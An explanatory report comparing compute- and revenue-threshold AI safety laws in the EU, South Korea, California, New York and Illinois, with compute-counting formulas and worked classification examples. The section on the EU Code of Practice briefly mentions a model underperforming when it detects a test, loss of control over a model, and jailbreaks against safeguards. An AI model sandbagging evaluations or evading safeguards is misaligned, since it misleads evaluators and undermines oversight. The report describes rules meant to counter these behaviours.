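# Narrow, threshold-based duties for general-purpose AI with systemic risk: how the EU, South Korea and US states draw the line

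## What the narrow design is and where it came from

Narrow, threshold-based AI regulation places the heaviest duties on a few general-purpose models, or on the few companies that train them. The law sets a minimum, such as an amount of computing power or a company's annual revenue, and developers below it have few or no duties. The European Union, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois have all enacted rules of this kind since 2024. Developers above the minimum must examine their models for severe risks, such as helping someone make biological weapons, and explain how they manage those risks. In most of these places, they must also report serious incidents to an authority. A broad regime, by contrast, applies its main duties to all models, all public services or a whole field of use such as hiring, whatever the size of the model.

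### Models, systems and training compute

A general-purpose AI model is trained on broad data, can do many different tasks, and can be built into many products by other companies. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, defines such a model by its "significant generality" and its competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), or SB 53, uses the older term "foundation model" for much the same thing. In ordinary usage, "frontier models" are the most capable of these models. US state law defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations.

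An AI model is the trained network, in effect a very large file of numbers. An AI system is the product people use, which combines a model with an interface and other parts. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on OpenAI's GPT models. Thousands of systems sold by other companies can use the same model, which is a problem for a law that sorts AI by its use. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) point out in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that a general-purpose model has no set purpose, so it does not fit into risk categories based on purpose. Rules that apply to the model itself avoid this problem.

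Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. Multiplying the computers' speed by the number of seconds they ran gives a rough estimate. If 10,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, together they perform 4 × 10^18 a second and reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 290 days.

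In these laws, "FLOP" means a total number of floating-point operations, while "FLOP per second" is a speed. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an early commentary on the EU deal, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, both wrongly expand the abbreviation as operations per second. A threshold based on speed would be useless as a test of a model, since a slow cluster can reach any total if it runs for long enough.

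Lawmakers care about total training compute because they want to regulate capability and cannot easily measure it. Models have tended to become more capable as developers used more compute to train them. Testing capability directly means waiting for a finished model and then agreeing on which tests count, and *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes how costly and contested those tests were in 2023. Compute is a single number, and developers have a good idea of it before training starts. The California Legislature gave weight to these qualities. When a state agency reviews the law's definitions, it must consider whether a company can determine its status before it begins to train, how complex that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two criteria but less well on the third, because outsiders often have to estimate figures that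 developers do not publish.

Nobody involved seems to have expected the stand-in to remain a good one permanently. Under a recital in the EU AI Act, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk, so the number has to remain predictive. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and want lawmakers to be able to change both the value of a threshold and what it measures.

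### Where "materiality" comes from

The word "material" comes from financial disclosure law, where a listed company has to tell its investors only what is material. The US Supreme Court gave the usual test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), which held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. This limit saves companies from reporting trivia and shareholders from having to read it.

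Applied to AI, a materiality test is any stated minimum of size, capability, reach, revenue, change or harm below which a duty does not arise. Most AI statutes have such tests without using the word "materiality". The EU's top tier is defined by "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's guidance applies a "significant change" test to altered models.

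SB 53, by contrast, uses "material" repeatedly without defining it. Under the California Legislature's text, a catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material". A large developer that makes a "material modification" to its safety framework, the written plan for finding and reducing severe risks, must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. No covered developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk. Similar language in securities law is judged from the viewpoint of a reasonable shareholder, but SB 53 has no equivalent, so a developer has to guess whose judgement will decide whether a change to its framework is material. Whether a company is covered at all is mostly clearer, because that depends on numbers.

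### How 10^26 and 10^25 got into the law

Researchers were discussing the figure of 10^26 before it appeared in any law. In July 2023 Markus Anderljung and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, suggested a simple rule that would treat any foundation model above a certain amount of compute as potentially dangerous. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* quotes the amount they gave: "for example 10^26 FLOP". On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report to the federal government on models above 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The order set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It is unclear whether its drafters took the 10^26 figure from the paper.

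President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, about fifteen months after it was issued. According to CSIS, the order's compute threshold is still the reference point for most US state bills. The statutes in California, New York and Illinois all repeat the order's wording "integer or floating-point operations", but none includes its separate threshold for biological models.

In the EU, the harder question was whether to regulate models at all. The Commission's 2021 proposal imposed duties on AI systems according to their use. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the Slovenian presidency of the Council excluded general-purpose AI, the French presidency brought it back in for high-risk uses, and in December 2022 the Council settled on a text that still covered only those uses. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT the week before. Under the Council's text, a model developer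 could have avoided the duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service.

The European Parliament went much further in June 2023. Its position would have required every foundation model, large or small, to go through risk reduction with independent experts involved. Gstrein and colleagues report that France, Germany, Italy and Spain were among the governments that resisted in the negotiations that autumn. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session. The deal set light duties for all general-purpose models and heavy duties for those with systemic risk. This tiered structure resembles the EU's Digital Services Act, under which every online platform has basic duties and the very large ones have more.

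Negotiators then had to decide where the upper tier should start. They discussed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 and chose 10^25, a tenth of the American figure. The reason for the difference is unclear. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* could not determine how the lower threshold related to the "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" that the researchers had in mind. The two thresholds probably served different purposes. The EU wanted to cover the most advanced models already on the market, and a threshold of 10^26 would have covered no model publicly known in December 2023. The US order was meant to gather reports on future models.

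CSIS used estimates from the research group Epoch AI to count three models above 10^26 in May 2026 and around fifteen more in the gap between 10^25 and 10^26. Both counts depend on what outsiders could estimate, and they predate the large releases of the following months, so the number above 10^26 is probably higher by now.

### From SB 1047 to the state laws and South Korea

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million of compute to train, as well as fine-tuned versions above lower thresholds for both. According to CSIS, the bill went well beyond the AI Act. It put duties on computing cluster operators and auditors as well as developers, and it required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting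 among other things that it covered only the largest and most expensive models.

Newsom then commissioned the study that became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published by Bommasani and colleagues in June 2025. The report took no position on any bill. It recommended more transparency, whistleblower protections and an incident reporting system. Wiener intended his next bill, SB 53, to put those recommendations into law.

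SB 53 became narrower as it moved through the California legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the official analysis for the hearing of 11 September 2025, calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and lists the changes since the committee last saw it. The revenue threshold for a large developer had risen from $100 million to $500 million, and the maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million. The bill no longer required independent audits from 2030 or let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and California became, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the first US state with a statute aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI.

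The governor had complained that a size test would miss small but dangerous models, but a year later he signed SB 53, which kept the size test and added a revenue test for the heaviest duties. The main change was that the duties became lighter. SB 53 requires developers to publish their plans, follow them and report incidents, and it has no shutdown requirement. In its findings, the California Legislature said it kept the law narrow partly to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledged that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

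SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It sets no delayed start for developers' duties, and under California's constitution an ordinary statute takes effect on the first 1 January that comes at least 90 days after enactment. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) and DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), both law-firm notes, give this date, but CSIS gives January 2027. The 2027 dates in the statute are deadlines for state agencies to produce reports, which may explain the error.

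New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, started out closer to SB 1047. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 combined thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs. It also had a tier with a lower cost threshold for distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model. CSIS links that tier to the alarm over Chinese developer DeepSeek's low-cost R1 model in January 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes, which the legislature then had to pass separately. She signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The changes replaced much of the act's text with California's. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats SB 53's 10^26 and $500 million tests nearly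 word for word and sets a start date of 1 January 2027.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The act uses the same two thresholds. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes one real difference, that Illinois is the first state to require covered companies to hire independent auditors. California had dropped that requirement.

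South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, before any of the US state laws, as a general statute meant largely to promote the industry. Only one article, Article 32, contains the compute test. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* summarises it, an operator whose AI system took more than a set amount of cumulative compute to train must identify and reduce risks and send the results to the science ministry. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The EU's compute-based tier had applied since August 2025, so Korea was the first country, but not the first jurisdiction, with such a rule. Officials presented the Act that week as a world first, and The Korea Herald contrasted Korea's technical threshold with the EU's regulation of AI by application, which is only part of the EU's approach. The ministry believed at the time that no existing model, Korean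 or foreign, met the Act's criteria.

### The binding regimes, and how common they are

The table sets out the regimes that bind developers, in order of start date. For the EU it shows only the top tier.

| Regime | In force | Unit regulated | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | 2 August 2025 (the Act itself: 1 August 2024) | Model | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP; or designation by the Commission |
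| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Company, through its frontier models | More than 10^26 operations; heaviest duties only above $500 million annual revenue |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act, Article 32 | 22 January 2026 | AI system | Cumulative training compute above a level set by decree |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Company, through its frontier models | Same two figures as California |
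| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 1 January 2027 for most provisions; 1 January 2028 for safety frameworks and audits | Company, through its frontier models | Same two figures as California |

The differences in the third column have practical effects. In the EU, a company can have one model inside the top tier and another outside it. In the US states, a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts to train a large enough model, and the extent of its duties then depends on its revenue.

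Five regimes use the narrow design, which makes it common among the few jurisdictions that bind model developers at all. Most countries bind none. Japan has an AI statute, but the Future of Privacy Forum finds no risk tiers in it and no penalties beyond naming and shaming. The five regimes are also not independent of one another. New York copied California, Illinois drew on both, and all three took their compute figure from a revoked federal order. CSIS adds that many of the same companies, researchers and campaign groups advised on the European and the American rules. The agreement between these laws therefore shows that the idea spreads easily, but it is weak evidence that 10^25 or 10^26 is the right threshold.

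The EU and Korean laws are also only partly narrow. The EU's Act imposes basic duties on the provider, its word for the developer, of every general-purpose model on the EU market. These include technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, although open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork. Separate rules cover high-risk uses such as recruitment and law enforcement, regardless of the model's size. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the 2024 text, so the start dates for those rules should be checked against it. In Korea, most of the duties concern "high-impact" uses in fields such as energy, health care and lending, and Article 32 is a small part of the law. Only the three American statutes are entirely narrow, since a developer whose models all stay at or below 10^26 operations has no duties under any of them.

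## Working out whether a model is covered

All five regimes start with the developer's own estimate of the number of operations used to train the model. In the EU, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it should not be covered. South Korea adds two conditions that require judgement. The US states use revenue to decide how much a covered company has to do.

### Estimating training compute

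A developer that knows its model's design can count the operations directly. For most language models there is a shortcut:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and D is the number of training tokens (fragments of words), counting repeats. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Running a token forward through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, takes about four more.

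The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) recommend this formula and work through several examples. In one, training a language model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. In another, a model is trained on 61 billion distinct tokens 164 times over, so D is about 10 trillion.

The Commission's formula is for "dense" models, which use every parameter to process each token. Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only part of the network. For these models, P should be the number of active parameters, meaning those used for a given token. The guidelines do not state this explicitly, but it follows from their general method of multiplying the number of passes by the operations in each pass.

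The shortcut also ignores the work of comparing each token with the others in its context, the stretch of text that the model handles at once. The Commission treats this work as negligible if the model has far more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the context, a condition that any large language model easily meets. This looks like a mistake. *Scaling laws for neural language models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), which the Commission cites, compares context length with the network's width (how many numbers represent each token inside it), not its parameter count. By that measure, a network 16,000 numbers wide needs about 4% more compute per token than the shortcut estimates at a context of 8,000 tokens, and roughly twice as much at 200,000. Developers tend to do most of their training at shorter contexts, so this rarely changes the total much. But a developer close to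 a threshold that trained heavily on long documents shouldn't rely on the shortcut.

The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L how long they ran in seconds, H their peak speed in operations per second, and U the average share of that peak they achieved. The Commission's example is an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. With a peak of 300 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation, the total is about 10^23 FLOP.

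The estimate is weakest on utilisation, which a developer can read from its logs but an outsider has to guess. Guessing 50% when the true figure was 35% makes the estimate more than 40% too high. Numerical precision is another source of error. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so a developer that trained with 8-bit numbers has to use the chip's 8-bit peak speed, which is often about double its 16-bit speed.

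Developers may use either method, or another, if they document their assumptions and believe the result is accurate to within 30%. The American statutes don't include a margin of error.

### What goes into the total

Neither formula specifies which work to count. The EU threshold applies to "cumulative" compute, which includes pre-training (the long first run on broad data), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, according to Recital 111 in the Act's explanatory preamble. The European Commission turns this into a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

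Synthetic data, meaning training material that a model produces, can add a lot to the compute total. If the data is not publicly accessible, the developer must count the compute used to generate it, including the compute for samples it discarded. Suppose a developer has its model write 100 answers of equal length and then trains it on the best ten. Generation uses forward passes, which take two operations per parameter per token, while training takes six. The total is therefore (2 × 100) + (6 × 10) = 260 units. A developer that counted only the training would report 60, less than a quarter of the total.

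The guidelines do not name reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives scores and adjusts its parameters to score better. The compute used for the adjustments counts, because the guidelines include any compute that directly updates parameters. The compute used to generate the attempts probably counts too, since this is much like generating private synthetic data. Training a separate "reward model" to do the scoring does not count, because the Commission excludes such auxiliary models.

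The same list excludes compute used for safety testing and other evaluations, failed experiments, and research that helped only by teaching the staff something. When a model is distilled from a larger parent model, the compute used to generate the parent's outputs counts if those outputs are private, but the far larger amount used to train the parent does not. If a developer instead builds on the parent's weights (its trained parameters), the compute that produced those weights counts toward the total.

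The rules elsewhere are less detailed. A draft notice from South Korea's science ministry, quoted in a filing by the software industry group BSA (2026), would count "any training-related computation, including data pre-processing and fine-tuning". Companies could leave out computation that made no "substantial contribution" to the model's capabilities, but BSA complains, with some reason, that the draft never defines the phrase. California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. It does not mention synthetic data, and a cautious developer would include it.

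### The EU: two compute lines and a right to argue

An EU developer must first decide whether its model is general-purpose. The Act's definition has no numerical threshold, so the European Commission provides an indicative one. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or can turn text into images or video. For this test, the developer counts only compute that directly updated the parameters, which is a narrower measure than cumulative compute.

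The 10^23 threshold is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, but parameter count doesn't determine which of the Commission's own examples exceed it. The model with 3.8 billion parameters is below the threshold, while one with 600 million is above it, at 1.3 × 10^23, because its developer used 36 trillion tokens.

A model's capabilities take precedence over the compute figure in deciding whether it is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while a smaller one that competently handles a wide range of tasks is. To be covered, the model must also reach the EU market, wherever its developer is based. A free release can count. The European Commission explains in its published answers to common questions that purely internal use can also count if the developer relies on the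 model to provide a product or service to others in the EU, or if that use affects people's rights there.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities and so belongs in the systemic-risk tier. The Digital Omnibus did not change this threshold, which is still 10^25 in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a consolidated text from 27 July 2026.

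The European Commission's *Article 52*, from the same consolidation, gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission, counted from the day the model meets the requirement or the day it becomes known that it will. Developers usually know in advance, because large training runs need compute booked well ahead. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the training compute before pre-training starts and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate is over the threshold. The notice must give the figure to two significant digits and explain the method. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep tracking the total for as long as the model is in use, because the company's own later training adds to it.

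Article 51 puts a model in the top tier because of its capabilities, and training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that it has them. On a plain reading, a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP that matched the best in the world would already be in the tier, and its developer would have to notify the European Commission. The Commission, however, expects nothing from developers below 10^25 FLOP unless it has designated their model. Its guidance does not bind the Court of Justice, which has the final say on what the Act means. But only the Commission can enforce these duties, so such a developer probably faces little risk before a designation.

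When a developer notifies the European Commission that its model is above the threshold, it may argue that the model is an exception. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call into question the presumption that the model presents systemic risk. The Commission wants evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark scores, along with details of the model's design and data. Safety measures don't help the developer's case, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still presents systemic risk and that the safeguards are part of how the developer manages it.

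The more promising argument is that the model is no longer among the leaders. The Commission accepts that the level of capability needed for the top tier will rise over time, and it will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25. A developer therefore has a plausible case if its model is slightly over that threshold and trails the leaders on most benchmarks, and the case should get stronger as the leaders improve. The duties still apply from the moment the model meets the condition until the Commission tells the developer that it has accepted the argument. If the facts behind that decision later change substantially, the developer has to notify the Commission again.

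The Commission can also designate a model as top-tier, whatever its training compute, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria are in Annex XIII, and those the European Commission lists in the recital include the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use. In the 2024 text, the annex also presumes that a model has a high impact through its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. In theory, a very widely used model trained with little compute could therefore enter the tier without being especially capable.

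Duties after such a designation start when the Commission informs the developer. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. If a developer should have notified the Commission and did not, the Commission can still designate its model. The duties then date back to when the model met the condition, and the developer may face a fine.

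Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission treats all versions that the same developer builds from one large pre-training run as a single model, so a release with a new name may still qualify for the later deadline.

### South Korea: three conditions, all required

The Korean act's enforcement decree, which took effect with the act, adds two conditions to the act's compute threshold, though summaries often mention only the threshold. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a Korean law firm's client note, sets out the test under Article 32 of the act and Article 24 of the decree: training must have used at least 10^26 operations, the AI must apply cutting-edge technology, and it must be likely to have widespread and significant effects on fundamental rights. BSA's version of the effects condition also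 mentions human life and physical safety. According to both, a model must meet all three conditions to fall under Article 32.

The South Korean test is easy to get wrong. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's summary from the week after the act took effect, gives compute as the only test, citing an earlier public notice about the decree. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes the September 2025 drafts as covering systems above 10^26 "or otherwise designated" as frontier or high-risk, which would make the figure sufficient but not necessary. BSA sets out all three conditions but a page later mistakenly writes that any AI above the compute threshold is in scope.

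The two extra conditions are hard to apply. The standard for "cutting-edge" presumably rises as the field advances, so a model could meet it at launch and fail it two years later without changing. The effects condition is difficult to assess for a general-purpose model because its effects depend on what other companies build with it. The science ministry's view in January 2026 that no existing model met the criteria offers limited guidance, because it's unclear which condition it thought the largest models failed.

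On the day the act took effect, the ministry published guidelines on how to decide whether Article 32 applies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines*. They are a non-binding reference aid. Baker Botts reports that the September 2025 draft offered three ways to measure compute: a theoretical estimate, a statistical estimate and hardware logs.

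The ministry's notice is supposed to supply the binding detail, but it was still a draft when BSA commented on it on 24 August 2026. BSA asked the ministry to wait for a working group that is reviewing the whole act, including whether a compute threshold is still the right criterion. BSA also wants the notice to specify whether Article 32 applies to models or to the systems built on them, which is unclear in both the act and the draft. Anyone classifying a model for Korea should check whether a final notice has appeared and whether it changes the test. Shin & Kim report that the ministry has promised at least a year's grace on investigations and fines, with exceptions for very serious cases such as loss of life.

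### The US states: compute, then revenue

SB 53 has the simplest test. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model with more than 10^26 operations, even if the model isn't on sale. California has no equivalent of the EU's designation power, so a model below the threshold isn't covered, however capable or popular it is. A developer above the threshold can't avoid coverage by showing that its model isn't especially capable.

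A frontier developer counts as "large", and has heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. All their revenue counts, including revenue unrelated to AI. A small laboratory owned by a retail group could therefore be "large" even if an independent start-up with an identical model is not.

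New York and Illinois differ from California only in their later start dates, so a company should expect its status in California to carry over to both once their statutes apply. Older commentary on New York's RAISE Act can be misleading because much of it describes the June 2025 version, which had a cost test and a tier for distilled models that the amendments removed.

### Two models under every regime

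For a hypothetical model with 200 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. On Nvidia H100 chips, with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation, that is about 10 million chip-hours, or six weeks on 10,000 chips. A larger model with a trillion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens comes to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, or eight weeks on 50,000 chips. Both examples assume a general-purpose language model on the EU market and a total that includes every stage that counts.

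| Regime | Smaller model (1.8 × 10^25), any revenue | Larger model (1.2 × 10^26), revenue $200 million | Larger model, revenue $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Presumed to have systemic risk; developer must notify | Same | Same |
| South Korea, Article 32 | Not covered | Covered only if the other two conditions also hold | Same |
| California | Not covered | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
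| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Not covered | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
| Illinois, from 1 January 2027 | Not covered | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |

The smaller model is in the EU's top tier but outside every other regime, even if its developer is one of the world's richest companies. The EU's classification and Korea's three conditions don't depend on revenue, although Shin & Kim note that a foreign company may have to appoint a representative in Korea because of its revenue.

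A company's status can also change while its model stays the same. If the larger model's developer had revenue of $300 million in 2025 and $900 million in 2026, California treats it as an ordinary frontier developer throughout 2026 and as a large frontier developer from 1 January 2027.

Precision matters more for the larger model. Applying the EU's 30% margin to the smaller model gives a range of about 1.3 to 2.3 × 10^25, all of it above the EU threshold. For the larger model, the same margin gives a range of 0.84 to 1.56 × 10^26, which includes the American and Korean threshold. Its developer needs a better estimate than the shortcut formula provides, or should assume that the model is over the threshold.

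The most common mistake in classifying a model is probably to count only the main training run. Suppose the larger model in the example had 15 trillion pre-training tokens instead of 20 trillion. Pre-training would then take 9 × 10^25 operations, and the developer might conclude that the model is not covered in California. But suppose the developer also used reinforcement learning, in which the model generated 5 trillion tokens of attempts and trained on 2 trillion of them. That training adds 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which brings the total to 1.02 × 10^26. Generating the attempts adds another 10^25 if it counts, but the model exceeds California's threshold of 10^26 even without it.

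Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data can also push a model over the EU's threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. If 3 trillion of those tokens are private synthetic text from a model twice its size, generating them took at least another 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is then at least 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer has to notify.

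Using the total parameter count instead of the active count causes an error in the other direction. If the smaller model is a mixture-of-experts design with 1.2 trillion parameters, of which 200 billion are active, putting the total into the formula gives 1.08 × 10^26. This is six times too high and would wrongly classify the company as a frontier developer in California. Journalists and legislators are especially likely to make this mistake because published descriptions of models often give the total first.

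When a smaller model is distilled from a larger one's outputs, the EU guidelines exclude the larger model's 1.2 × 10^26 from the smaller model's total, and SB 53 does not mention that compute. The smaller model therefore stays below 10^26. If a distilled model is also below 10^25, only the EU's regime, out of the five, can apply its heaviest duties to it, and only if the European Commission designates the model.

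## Working out which duties follow

In the EU and South Korea, a covered developer must find and reduce severe risks and account for its work to a regulator. The US states require large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing those risks and follow it. The table compares the heaviest tier of duties in each place, leaving out incident reporting, which all five regimes require.

| Duty | EU, systemic-risk tier | South Korea, Article 32 | US states, large frontier developers |
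|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Not named in the AI Act; expected under the Code of Practice | Risk management programme, filed with the science ministry | Write, publish and follow one |
| Risk assessment and model evaluation | Required, including adversarial testing | Required; quarterly updates under the guidelines | As the developer's own framework provides |
| Mitigation | Required | Required | As the developer's own framework provides |
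| Security of model weights | Required | No separate duty apparent | Framework must describe it |
| Publication | Summaries, where needed to manage the risk (Code) | None apparent | Framework and a report on each new model, with redactions |
| Outside evaluation | Expected under the Code, with exceptions | In-house group independent of the development team | Disclose any use of outsiders; Illinois adds a yearly audit from 2028 |
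| Whistleblower protection | Through a general EU directive | None apparent | California and Illinois, but not New York |

### What the threshold adds

Every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market must document the model, have a copyright policy, summarise the training data, and inform the companies that build on the model. CSIS lists only the first two of these basic duties.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, from July 2025, gives the details in three chapters. According to the European Commission, the transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers, while the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few with models in the top tier. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes the first two. A company that signs them keeps old versions of its model documentation for ten years and answers requests from downstream companies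 within 14 days. Its web crawlers must obey robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers may not copy from a website, and the company must give copyright holders a contact for complaints.

Only developers of top-tier models must check whether their models could help someone build a weapon. Open-source developers also lose their exemption from some of the paperwork at that tier.

Most of California's safety duties depend on revenue. A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. New York requires the same contents, which the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists as the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any restrictions on use. All of this could fit on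 a product page. The developer must also report critical safety incidents and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and in California it may not retaliate against whistleblowers. It does not need a safety framework or have to publish a risk assessment.

CSIS describes SB 53 as covering only developers above the revenue line, which misses this lighter tier. The mistake may not matter much in practice, because California's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, as corporate privacy lawyer Haley Fine points out in *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*. New York's penalties also apply only to large frontier developers.

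The larger model in the worked example has 1.2 × 10^26 operations and a developer earning $200 million a year. In California, that developer publishes the short report and has no duty to assess the model's risks. In the EU, it has every duty in the top tier, although the Code allows small and medium-sized companies to write less detailed reports.

### The EU's four duties and the Code's ten commitments

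Article 55 of the AI Act adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. The article gives few specifics. According to CSIS, legislators left the details to a code of practice because the technology was so new.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The chapter's ten commitments are easiest to follow in the order a developer would meet them.

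A developer first writes a safety framework that defines risk tiers for its models, mostly in terms of capability, and describes the safeguards needed at each tier. The framework must also include an estimate of when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The developer must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. It must then give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days.

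The framework also sets "trigger points" for lighter tests during development. The developer chooses these, and they can be amounts of compute, dates, stages of development or changes in user access. Kyrychenko and colleagues wrongly describe them as compute thresholds that bring new legal duties.

Before release comes a full risk assessment. Four risks are always on the list:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents
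- loss of control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The developer must also look for other systemic risks, for example to fundamental rights or public health. For each one, it works out how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

The chapter requires a developer's testers to get at least as much out of the model as a realistic attacker could. Otherwise, a model can look safer than it is, either because the testers did not try hard enough to bring out what it can do or because it underperforms when it detects a test. Testers should have enough time and access to a version with the fewest safeguards, if one exists. The chapter considers 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods.

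The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that fail. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must not go ahead and has to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This is the closest any of the five regimes comes to banning dangerous releases, but it is weaker than it sounds because the developer writes the criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Office reads the developer's justification as a check.

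Safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, such as jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). Each developer also states which attackers its security is meant to stop. The minimum includes insiders and a criminal group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. It doesn't name hostile states, but developers must also cover any "other expected threat actors", and a company with one of the world's leading models would struggle to argue that it doesn't expect attacks from hostile states. Specific measures include a register of every device that stores the weights, encryption, and limits on how many people have direct access. A model is exempt from the security requirements if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

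All of this goes into a model report, which the developer must normally give the AI Office by the time it releases the model. In the report, the developer explains why the risks are acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see some of the raw evidence alongside the developer's account. The public may get much less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk.

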